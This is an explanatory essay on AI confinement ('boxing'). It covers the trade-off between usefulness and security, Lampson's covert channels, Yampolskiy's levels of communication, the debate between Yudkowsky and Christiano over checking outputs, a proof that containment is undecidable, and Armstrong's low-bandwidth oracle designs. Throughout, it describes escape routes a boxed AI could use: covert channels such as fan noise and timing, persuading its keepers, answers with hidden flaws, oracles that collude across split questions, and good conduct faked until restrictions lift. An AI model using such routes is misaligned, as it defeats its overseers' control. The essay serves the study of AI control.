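# Whether a confined AI can be useful: communication against security in boxed systems

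## What it means to confine an AI

A confined AI, or boxed AI, is a system whose developers restrict what it can take in from the world and what it can send out. Confinement is a precaution for systems that people do not yet trust. A machine with no internet connection, no robot arm and a single supervised screen has few ways to hurt anyone, whatever its goals are. Researchers also call confinement boxing or containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the terms interchangeably. Confinement also makes a system less useful, because most of the channels it could use to do harm are ones it needs to do useful work.

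Suppose a laboratory keeps a very capable AI on a sealed computer and asks it for a new drug against tuberculosis. The system needs the structure of the bacterial protein to attack, a good deal of chemistry, and a record of which compounds have poisoned people in the past. It would probably do better with data from failed trials and patient records as well. To be useful, its answer must include at least the formula of a molecule, and the chemists will also want to know how to make the molecule, why it should work and which side effects to watch for. All of this travels over channels, meaning paths by which information passes into or out of the system. Closing every channel would make the system useless, but leaving them wide open would let a system with bad aims learn from the patient records and use what it learned to write pages of persuasive text.

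The danger from a confined AI's inputs is less obvious than the danger from its outputs. In ordinary computer security, people mostly know which information is sensitive, but Babcock and colleagues point out that a capable AI trying to escape could use hardware manuals, personal details about the researchers, books on negotiation, or even novels, which teach psychology. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lists this "information in-leaking" among the ways confinement can fail.

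An AI could also use covert channels, which are paths that nobody meant for communication. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses the noise to send Morse code. Chen and colleagues mention the varying gap between two beeps of a sound card, and Babcock and colleagues mention the machine's power consumption. A covert channel needs someone or something to pick up the signal, so the fan matters only if a listener is in earshot, but that receiver may be one the laboratory hasn't thought about.

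### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this difficulty long before any AI needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the result of the computation but doesn't want any of the data to reach the program's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak will usually leave no sign.

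Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. In the crude ones, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes a file where the owner can find it, or sends the owner's program a message. Others are harder to forbid. The owner must receive a bill, and the exact amount can encode part of the data. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. The service can also use file locks. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another has it open, the service can signal by opening or closing the file, and the owner's program can detect this by trying to open it too.

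The subtlest leak on the list needs no file. Lecture notes from the University of North Carolina describe how it works. To send a 1, the service computes hard for a fixed interval, and to send a 0, it sleeps for the same interval. A partner program on the same machine reads the message by watching the system load. Other programs make the load noisy, but the noise only slows the message down. As Lampson observed, a suitable code will get the information through reliably however small the service's effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero.

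Complete isolation, in which a program may not call on any other program, would stop all of this. Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical", since even reading a disk involves the operating system, and other programs can observe the effects. He preferred masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into a channel that outsiders can see. For instance, the customer would work out the bill and the service's owner would accept or refuse it, much as firms do with purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce the customer's specifications by slowing the program down or generating extra disk traffic to hide the real traffic. Lampson conceded that this might take a lot of resources, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

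Two years later Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he found that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels imposed a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". So the trade-off between security and usefulness already existed in the 1970s, for programs with no intelligence.

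Confining an AI is harder in one respect than the problem Lampson described. His customer worried about what the service might leak to its owner, but could trust the main output not to leak because it went only to the customer. In the drug laboratory, the main output is itself a worry because it might mislead the people who read it. Masking does not help with this output, since the laboratory is asking for a formula it does not know and so cannot dictate in advance.

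Covert channels also remain a problem. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for AI agents, programs that pursue a task by taking many actions with tools. The system bans raw data streams, but the paper identifies four kinds of covert channel that remain. An agent can leak information through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a request at all, and its choice among acceptable summaries or phrasings. The countermeasures resemble Lampson's. The system releases requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to a standard size, and in sensitive settings forces them into templates. The stated aim is to make covert channels slow and easy to monitor, and the paper does not promise to remove them.

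### Counting what a channel can carry

Limiting a channel requires measuring it, usually by its bandwidth, which here means the amount of information it can carry, in bits. With n bits, a sender can distinguish 2ⁿ different messages. A yes or no takes 1 bit, a choice among 32 answers takes 5 bits (2⁵ = 32), and picking one compound from a library of about a million takes 20 bits. A page of English has perhaps 3,000 characters, which a computer ordinarily stores in 24,000 bits, and good compression still leaves thousands. Each added bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 3,000 bits allow a number of messages that is about 900 digits long.

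Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, states that in Lampson's case the owner can learn at most the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages sent through it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can therefore carry as much information as one pick from the million compounds, and a laboratory that asks one such question every day can receive up to 365 bits in a year.

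The count must also include everything the receiver can notice about an answer. Suppose the AI may say only yes or no, but may choose in which second of a minute to say it. It then has 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable replies, so the channel carries nearly 7 bits instead of one. Holding every answer until the minute is up restores the one-bit limit. If the AI may also decline to answer, silence is a third message.

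### Yampolskiy's levels of communication

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI. The title refers to the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would first confine superhuman AIs to simulated worlds and study them there. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from such systems while letting humanity benefit from them. It includes levels of communication, classified by how much information the AI and the outside world exchange, from no contact, through yes-or-no answers and multiple choice, to free conversation. The levels might work as follows in the drug laboratory.

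| Contact allowed | Most that one answer can carry | What the laboratory could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | Nothing |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Decide which of two compounds to test first |
| Multiple choice (32 options) | 5 bits | Pick the most promising of 32 compounds its chemists already have |
| Free conversation | Thousands of bits, with no fixed limit | Get a new molecule, ask how to make it, report a failed test and ask for a better one |

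The largest jump in usefulness comes between the last two rows. With multiple choice, people must write the list, so the AI can only rank ideas that someone has already had. To propose a new molecule, the AI must come up with the idea itself. The molecule's formula, in chemists' notation, may take only about fifty characters, or a few hundred bits, which is far more than a choice from a short list but far less than a conversation.

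Other authors have settled on strict limits on what the AI can communicate. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined Toby Ord's proposal for an oracle (an AI that affects the world only by answering questions) that can say only yes or no and that its keepers reset after every answer. Babcock, in a set of slides on containment, called a small number of multiple-choice questions the strictest possible policy, arguing that a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. When the limits are looser, the main fear is persuasion. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) warned that some advanced systems would have an incentive to talk their developers and operators into doing dangerous things, and a conversation lets them adjust the argument to the listener.

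Yampolskiy intended operators to loosen an AI's confinement in stages. As Chen and colleagues describe the procedure, operators begin with a high level of security and watch the system for a set time. If it proves safe, they return it to its initial state and move to the next, looser level, repeating this until they reach the level of communication they want. The reset resembles Lampson's earlier requirement that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Without the reset, an AI could learn about its operators at a strict level and use that knowledge at a looser one.

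Starting with strict limits is sensible, if only because nobody can undo a long conversation. But the procedure is a weaker test than it looks. An AI that can say only yes or no has no opportunity to persuade anyone, so its good conduct at that level is weak evidence of how it will behave in a conversation. Babcock and colleagues also expect an unsafe system of roughly human ability to have a motive for falsifying tests, and a system that understood the procedure would have good reason to behave well until the restrictions were lifted. Another drawback is that each reset discards whatever the system had worked out about tuberculosis.

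### Three separate questions

Arguments about boxing often conflate three questions: whether the box contains the AI, whether the AI's output is safe, and whether that output is useful. The answers can differ for the same box.

Most of the older discussion is about whether the AI can escape the box. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, names two challenges, keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. Babcock and colleagues looked up the major products for sealing off untrusted software and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, would keep the AI off the internet, but they note that it would not stop the AI from tampering with its own tests or with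 the equipment that monitors it. Yampolskiy thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely and offers the protocol as a way to gain time.

An AI that never escapes its box can still do harm through the approved channel. For example, it could name a compound that cures tuberculosis but ruins the liver ten years later, and the laboratory itself would release the drug. Limiting the number of bits the AI can send doesn't rule this out, because bits measure how many different messages are possible, not what effect each would have. Schroeder de Witt makes this point about leaks of confidential data. A program with no aims of its own has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a record. But a program that reasons strategically, and shares enough background with the receiver for both to settle on the same fact, can use its one available bit to reveal whether a person is likely to default on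 a loan. The cap still limits how much information leaks, but it no longer limits the harm. It does still protect the person when the harm depends on many bits, as when only the complete record would be damaging. The argument concerns two parties who cooperate against a third, so it does not carry over unchanged to an AI whose only reader is the person asking.

A sealed computer that never prints anything is secure and harmless, but nobody would pay to build it. A useful answer must lead the laboratory to do something better than it would have done anyway, and the improvement must exceed the cost of the confinement. A correct one-bit answer is worth nothing if it only approves a compound that the chemists had already decided to test, but it could save years of work if it settled which of two equally promising compounds to develop and the chemists trusted it enough to act. The number of bits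 in an output is therefore as poor a measure of its usefulness as it is of its harm. Whether a confined AI can be useful depends on how fast usefulness and harm each fall as the channels narrow, and they need not fall at the same rate.

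## The case that a secure box is a useless one

Some writers on AI think that confining an AI reduces its usefulness along with the harm it can do, so that a secure box is useless. They differ in how strongly they claim this. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an observation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that people call a thing "impossible" both when a mathematical proof rules it out and when they can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky added that he had only ever meant that he couldn't see a way. A proof that every secure box is useless would settle the matter, but if people have only failed to think of a useful one, a single working design would prove them wrong.

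### Chalmers and the leakproof world

David Chalmers, whose "leakproof" singularity gave Yampolskiy his title, made the most general version of the argument in 2010. In a leakproof singularity, people would study AIs in a simulated world whose laws prevented anything the AIs did from having an effect outside it. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system that is useful, or even interesting, must affect people somehow. At the very least, they must look at it, and when they do, information passes from its world to theirs.

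Chalmers's argument is correct about perfect isolation, and it holds for any system, however intelligent. But it shows only that a useful box must let out some information, which Lampson took for granted when he let his customer read the result of the computation. A box that emits one yes or no a year and a box with an open internet connection both fail Chalmers's test.

Chalmers relied on claims about psychology to argue that a leak would lead to an escape. The developers can always release the system by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, and many of its benefits may depend on this. The system can tell them about the diseases it would cure if released. A system far beyond human intelligence could work out which messages would persuade them. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which a person plays the AI, on this point. Forbidding conversation would not be enough,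 because a system that has read human texts can model its observers and behave in ways that get them to open the box. The developers would therefore have to keep information about people from leaking in as well, and even then the system might infer facts about its designers from quirks in its world. Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence that wants to escape from a virtual world almost certainly will.

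*Oracle AI*, a reference entry on an AI safety forum, similarly argues that an oracle can be safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones, because such an intelligent agent could presumably have a deep impact through its channels for questions and answers, of which it has at least one each. The argument could fail at that presumption, since neither Chalmers nor the entry shows that even a very narrow channel is enough for a deep impact. A person who receives one digit a day is much harder to persuade than one who receives essays. The conclusion also depends on the system wanting to get out and on its readers having the power to let it out.

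Chalmers still saw value in boxes. He thought the prospects were better for AIs at human level or somewhat above it. He expected confinement to allow at least an initial period of observation, and judged it almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body from the start. He acknowledged that the host computer limits how fast a simulated AI can think and that simulating a whole physical world would take enormous processing power. Once people had decided that the systems were benign, he would have allowed limited communication and later more. The universal part of his argument therefore applies only to perfect isolation, and in the rest he warns about superintelligences that know a lot about their keepers.

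### Vinge's prisoner

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had objected to confinement earlier, on more practical grounds. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

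If a master takes one day to read a message and reply, the prisoner has a million days, or about 2,700 years, to plan the next one. But he also hears back only once every 2,700 years, so he can hardly ever find out whether a plan is working. However long he thinks, he can't learn a fact about his masters that he has no way to infer from the data link or his own knowledge. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce much understanding. He asked whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he expected the more advanced superhuman minds to differ from ours in more than speed.

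The masters also control when and how fast the machine runs. They can stop it while they read without losing anything, since they already have the answer they wanted. They can slow it down, as Chalmers suggested for simulated worlds, or erase its memory between questions, though both sacrifice some of the thinking they built it to do. Vinge's thought experiment is a good reason not to let a fast system think without limit and then act on whatever advice it offers, but it does not show that every form of confinement is impractical.

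Vinge made a different claim about rules. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the unrestricted one. He may well be right, but the restricted machine can still be worth having. A system that designs drugs half as well as an unrestricted one may still design them far better than any chemist.

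### Outputs that nobody can check

The best-known version of the case is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Yudkowsky counts an AI as useful only if it can do something "pivotal", meaning something that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the task takes. He notes that a sponge is very safe, but owning one won't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

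His argument about checking can be set out like this:

1. A useful output must enable people to do something pivotal.
2. People cannot do anything pivotal today, so the output must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and they have not.
3. People cannot foresee the consequences of a plan that relies on facts they don't know.
4. It is not safe to carry out an untrusted AI's plan without foreseeing its consequences.
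5. Therefore no output is both useful and safe to use after checking.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew then.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that people can't foresee what a plan will do if it relies on facts they don't know. Nearly everyone would agree that people could not have thought of such a plan themselves, but the argument also requires that they could not recognise a good plan when given one. The air conditioner example doesn't quite show this. Thirteenth-century readers with the parts could have built the machine and held a hand in front of it to feel the cold air. They would have learned that it cools a room, but not whether the fluid inside was poisonous.

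Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this premise in a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. The discussion that followed supplied examples: a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important paper without being able to write one, and testing a finished quantum computer is far easier than building it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a forum post about how its author's views differ from Christiano's, traces most of the difference to the question of how easy checking is.

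Yudkowsky's defenders have two good answers. The first, from the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is that people get their confidence in checking from studying what computer scientists call NP problems, which are by definition problems where a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. Nobody has a similarly quick test for whether a new drug will harm anyone within thirty years.

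The other answer is that Christiano's kind of example mostly involves people who were trying to make something work. An AI that wanted to deceive its readers would look for the flaw they were most likely to miss, and people miss flaws even when nobody is hiding them. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years. Chemists can't predict everything a molecule will do in the body from its formula, even one they designed, so they test it in cells, then animals, then patients. These tests catch many drugs that are dangerous by accident, but would probably pass a compound that someone had chosen because it ruins the liver ten years later. And if a failure would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, people can't learn from it and try again.

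The premise is strong when an untrusted system designs the plan and one failure is fatal, but it is false as a universal claim. A computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no person could have found it. Yudkowsky's side more or less accepts this. *AI boxing*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says a boxed AI might safely tell people which of a set of theorems have proofs, but objects that nobody knows how to save the world with that information. *Relevant limited AI*, another reference entry, says it is an open problem to find an AI that is limited enough to be safe but still able to prevent catastrophe.

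Once holders of this view grant the proofs, their argument depends on their definition of usefulness. By that definition a safe cure for tuberculosis is useless, because it does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A laboratory that wants the cure can agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote about world-saving plans and still have good reason to build the box. Christiano disliked the idea of pivotal acts altogether, and his example of an output that people might check was a contribution to alignment research. Many such contributions could be useful together even if no single one saved the world.

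Yudkowsky does not present the argument as a proof. *AGI Ruin* opens with a disclaimer that the problems it lists are solvable in principle, but that people are not on course to solve them in time. He also accepts that boxing can work on relatively weak systems.

### Does less harm mean less use?

People on internet forums often treat the trade-off between security and usefulness as almost total. In one exchange, someone asks how a superintelligent AI could hurt anybody if its only output is a text, due in a week, explaining how to make a perfect battery. The respondent answers with several short stories that end in disaster. In one, the AI requests a series of experiments that each look safe. In another, it provides 23 megabytes of factory blueprints, and the owner builds the factory. The respondent agrees that the owner could restrict the AI to "yes", "no" and "not sure", but says this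 would make it less useful still, because minimising the harm an AI can do is more or less the same as minimising its usefulness.

One part of this is certainly true. Let S be the set of answers that a box allows, B(S) the benefit of the best answer in the set, and H(S) the harm of the worst. If the developers forbid some answers and leave a smaller set T, then

B(T) ≤ B(S) and H(T) ≤ H(S),

because removing items from a set can't raise its maximum. Tightening the box therefore never increases the most good or the most harm that an answer could do. But the inequalities don't determine how far each one falls, and "more or less the same" is a claim about exactly that.

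Suppose the tuberculosis laboratory has a library of a million compounds, of which one is the cure and another is the most dangerous poison. If the developers delete nine tenths of the library at random, the cure and the poison each have a one in ten chance of surviving, and the forum argument is exactly right. If the chemists instead delete the 10,000 compounds they already know to be toxic, they will probably remove the poison and keep the cure. They could also do much worse than chance by forbidding chemical formulas but allowing pages of prose, which would block the cure and leave the AI free to persuade. Harm and usefulness fall together only to the extent that the people designing the box can't tell dangerous answers from useful ones, which brings back the dispute about checking. The chemists also have to find nearly all the bad answers, because an AI that means harm will pick the worst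 one left, while a single good answer is enough to make the box useful.

A more careful forum post proposes that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. This is plausible, since an agent with extra options can usually do at least as well as one without them. It helps explain why developers are drawn towards risk. But the proposal compares the safe agent only with a more dangerous one. A laboratory deciding whether a box is worth building also has to compare the boxed AI with having no AI at all.

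*AGI Ruin* gives a deeper reason to think that usefulness and danger go together. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about one applies to the other. He is probably right about abilities, but a box restricts access and leaves abilities intact. A driver who can handle any car but has only the red car's key can't drive the blue one. A box can therefore allow a useful task and block a dangerous one if the two need different access. But proposing a medicine and proposing a poison both require only permission to output a formula.

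### A theorem about arbitrary programs

The arguments so far have all depended on judgments about what clever systems could do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried instead to prove that containment is impossible. They started from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

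Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a similar procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm people. A control program would then block R if the report is "yes" and run it if the report is "no". The proof that no such procedure exists goes as follows.

1. Suppose that Harm exists. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
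2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
3. Running T is harmless in itself, because it is an isolated computation. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step.
4. Without running HaltHarm, give it to the harm-checker. The answer is "yes" exactly when T halts on I.
5. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

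To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and can harm people. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented the strongest possible reading of the result to the public.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must work on every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can't predict what an arbitrary program will do, but they can write a particular program whose behaviour they can partly predict, and they could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even Yampolskiy, who believes nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people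 can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no general test for alignment exists. They propose building AIs from a finite set of operations that developers have already proved to be aligned, and requiring every AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

An example in the original paper now supports this reply. To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to the busy beaver problem, which asks which program of a given size does the most before it halts. They noted that about 40 programs with just five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but no theorem ruled out solving the five-state case.

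Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs and answered that formal verification works only for very limited software, such as train scheduling. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, they argued, needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. On their view, a verifiable system would be too limited to be useful. They may be right, but this is an opinion about engineering that their proof does not support. Alfonseca went further when he told a reporter that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harms anyone (Pearson, 2016).

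Their answer also overlooks that a box restricts what a program can do, whatever the program is like inside. If the keepers switch the machine off after a fixed number of steps, whether T halts within that limit is decidable, since they can run T for that many steps and see. If the machine can print only yes or no, the keepers don't have to predict which it will print as long as either answer would be acceptable, which depends on the question and on what they plan to do with the answer. The box itself is ordinary engineering, and its designers can plan for verification from the start. A contributor to *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a forum discussion, suggested that engineers verify the software and hardware around the oracle so that nothing except its answers gets out, and thought this difficult but not impossible.

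Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the harmful runs and allowing all the others. Without the second requirement, a checker could be perfectly safe by blocking everything, or, more usefully, by approving only the programs it can prove harmless. But the theorem implies that any checker that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, adding those to a list of exceptions would produce the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. Perfect safety therefore always reduces usefulness to some extent when the checker has to handle every possible program, though the proof doesn't show that anyone would want to run the harmless programs it blocks.

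## The case that a short list of permitted answers is enough

One way to show that a secure box can be useful is to design one. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, examined methods of controlling an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

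Armstrong summarised the reasons in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. A sealed machine with no tools or factory can get out only by persuading or tricking people, and he thought engineers already had a good idea of how to build the physical barriers. He also argued that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely, because its designers don't have to write down a full set of human values. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free AI to have different values, but all would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

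This understates the work involved. Armstrong himself noted that a rule confining "the oracle" would also have to cover copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and groups of programs that together behave as it does. An accurate answer can also do harm, as a recipe for a poison would.

He expected a superintelligent oracle that could converse freely to persuade people to release it if escape served its goals. It might also supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off. So he recommended precautions beyond the box, such as resetting the oracle after each run and restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Letting it give a probability to three significant figures would raise the risk but reduce the number of follow-up questions people needed to ask.

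His most practical advice on what to ask was to choose questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. The keepers let the oracle answer many of these, then exhaustively check a random sample of the answers. They have to choose the sample afterwards, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might be honest only on those. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, the keepers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest are wrong. But an oracle that lied once in a million answers would have a 99.9% chance of passing the same test. Spot checks can show that an oracle is reliable on average, but they are a poor defence against one answer chosen to do great damage. A list of permitted answers is a better defence, because it limits how bad the worst answer can be.

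### How the low-bandwidth oracle works

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke worked out a design of this kind in 2017 and called it the low-bandwidth oracle. Their model assumes the worst about the oracle's motives and has it choose one output. Most outputs earn it a reward based on the quality of the answer. One output, e, is a message that gets its readers to release the oracle, which can then collect more reward than any honest answer would bring. An oracle that can print anything will therefore print e.

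The keepers now write a list L of permitted answers and leave e off it. The oracle would still prefer to send e but cannot, so its best option is to earn its reward by answering well. The design requires that nothing on the list be dangerous and that the oracle want the reward, but it doesn't require the oracle to be friendly.

The keepers can inspect every permitted answer to a multiple-choice question. For more open questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages. Inspection is much sounder, because nobody has measured K and even a "yes" is dangerous if the question was whether to launch a missile.

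The list is half of the question, and the other half is the rule for rewarding the oracle. Suppose that L contains five companies and the keepers want to know whose shares will do best over the coming week. They wait until the week is over, rank the companies from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and pay

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company that the oracle named, r(o) is its rank, and |L| is the number of items on the list.

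| Rank of the named company | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5 − 1) / 4 | 1 |
| 2 | (5 − 2) / 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (5 − 3) / 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (5 − 4) / 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | (5 − 5) / 4 | 0 |

The reward rule affects which company the oracle names. If one company is equally likely to finish first or last and another is certain to finish second, naming the risky company earns the oracle 0.5 on average, while naming the steady one earns it 0.75. The oracle will therefore name the steady company, even though it has no chance of finishing first. Keepers who want the company most likely to win should set the reward at 1 for first place and 0 for any other place.

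An episode is the period over which the oracle's reward counts, and it ends when the keepers give the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered it crucial that the oracle care about nothing beyond that point. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give answers that were each safe alone but together led to its escape.

### Answers that change the outcome

The keepers read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers and act on them, so giving an answer can help make it true. Suppose that without advice Ash's shares would rise by 4% and Birch's by 3%, while the other three companies stayed flat, and that investors who hear the oracle's choice push that company's shares up by a further 2 percentage points. Ash comes first if the oracle names it, but if the oracle names Birch, Birch comes first instead, rising 5% to Ash's 4%. Either answer earns full marks, so the oracle is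 partly deciding which company wins.

Armstrong and O'Rourke called a question "top answer preserving" when this doesn't happen. They add a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle stays silent. A question is top answer preserving if

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

where o′ ranges over the answers in L. On the left is the answer that would score best if the oracle said nothing. On the right is the answer that scores best when people hear it. If the investors added only half a point, Birch would reach 3.5% and still lose to Ash, so the top answer would be the same with or without the advice. The worst questions are those where the oracle can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one just by naming it.

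Many of the most useful questions look bad by this standard. If the tuberculosis laboratory asks which of its research projects is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, the money helps the prediction come true, and nobody finds out what the other projects would have achieved. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution was to fund both the recommended project and another that the keepers draw at random from the list, and to reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. Because both projects are funded, the money no longer favours the oracle's choice. The judgment of which project did better can be entirely subjective.

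In its simplest form, this device gives the oracle 1 if its project beats the random one and 0 if not. The average reward is the same as under the formula for ranked lists, because a project of rank r beats |L| − r of the |L| − 1 others, so its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival is exactly R(o). The laboratory therefore gets a fair estimate of the full ranking from only two projects. But the score hardly separates very good projects from the best. In a list of a million, the top project beats a random rival every time and the hundredth best does so 99.99% of the time.

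AI systems that were not built for confinement already give one-bit answers about research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads about two ideas for AI research and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Its accuracy was 63.6%, against 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results, and small models trained to reply with only the winner. Very short answers can be useful even when more than a third of them are wrong. With the first system's accuracy, a laboratory choosing between the two ideas in each of a hundred pairs would make about 14 more good choices than by tossing a coin.

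### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

Keepers might try to get a longer answer by asking several oracles for a piece each. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the keepers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible answers, so they need 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, and the keepers are confident that all of them are harmless.

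However, the keepers end up reading a pair of messages, and nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. If the keepers can't score either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The keepers combine the halves, read the result and release both oracles, which then collect far more reward than honest answers would have earned.

The remedy is to split the question so that people can verify the first answer before they ask for the second. They run the first oracle, check its answer, reward it and shut it down, and only then start the other. In the tuberculosis laboratory, the first oracle might choose which of 32 bacterial proteins to attack. The chemists disable that protein in a culture and see whether the bacteria die. The second oracle then chooses which of 32 compounds blocks the protein, which another experiment tests. The laboratory still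 receives 10 bits, but each oracle can earn its reward only by being right about its own part. Splitting a compound's catalogue number in two would not work, because the first half can't be tested on its own. Whether a question can be split this way depends on the subject, and many questions can't.

### The contest for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for useful questions that fit these restrictions, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Contest*. He set aside $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best to a counterfactual one, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to state how long the episode would last and how the keepers would score the answer before it ended. The oracle would run once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would be safe.

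His own example was a choice among a million AI safety projects, with the chosen project compared to a random one after a year. One entrant worried that people might treat a project differently if they knew the oracle had chosen it, and proposed a way to keep them from knowing. The oracle ranks a million experiments, and a computer program draws three at random. People carry out those three and a panel ranks the results before anyone sees the oracle's ranking. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten in random order. This guards well against bias, but ten names out of a million carry nearly 180 bits, so it gives up much of the protection of a short answer.

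In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020), Armstrong announced two joint winners for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", starts with a plan for building a safe AI and a human-written list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one line from the list, and its keepers pick another at random. The keepers spend a fixed time thinking about both, and the oracle is rewarded if its line proves more useful. A line that exposes a fatal flaw counts as very useful.

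The other winner, Wei Dai, proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. The answer gives coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, search more intrusively if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime is. Wei Dai said the scheme could support a "minimally intrusive police state". It also allows more possible answers than its category suggests. Dividing the Earth's surface into squares 100 metres across gives about 51 billion locations, and with 16 places to look in each, an answer carries about 40 bits. The protection comes more from the form of the answer than from the number of bits, since a location leaves little room for an argument.

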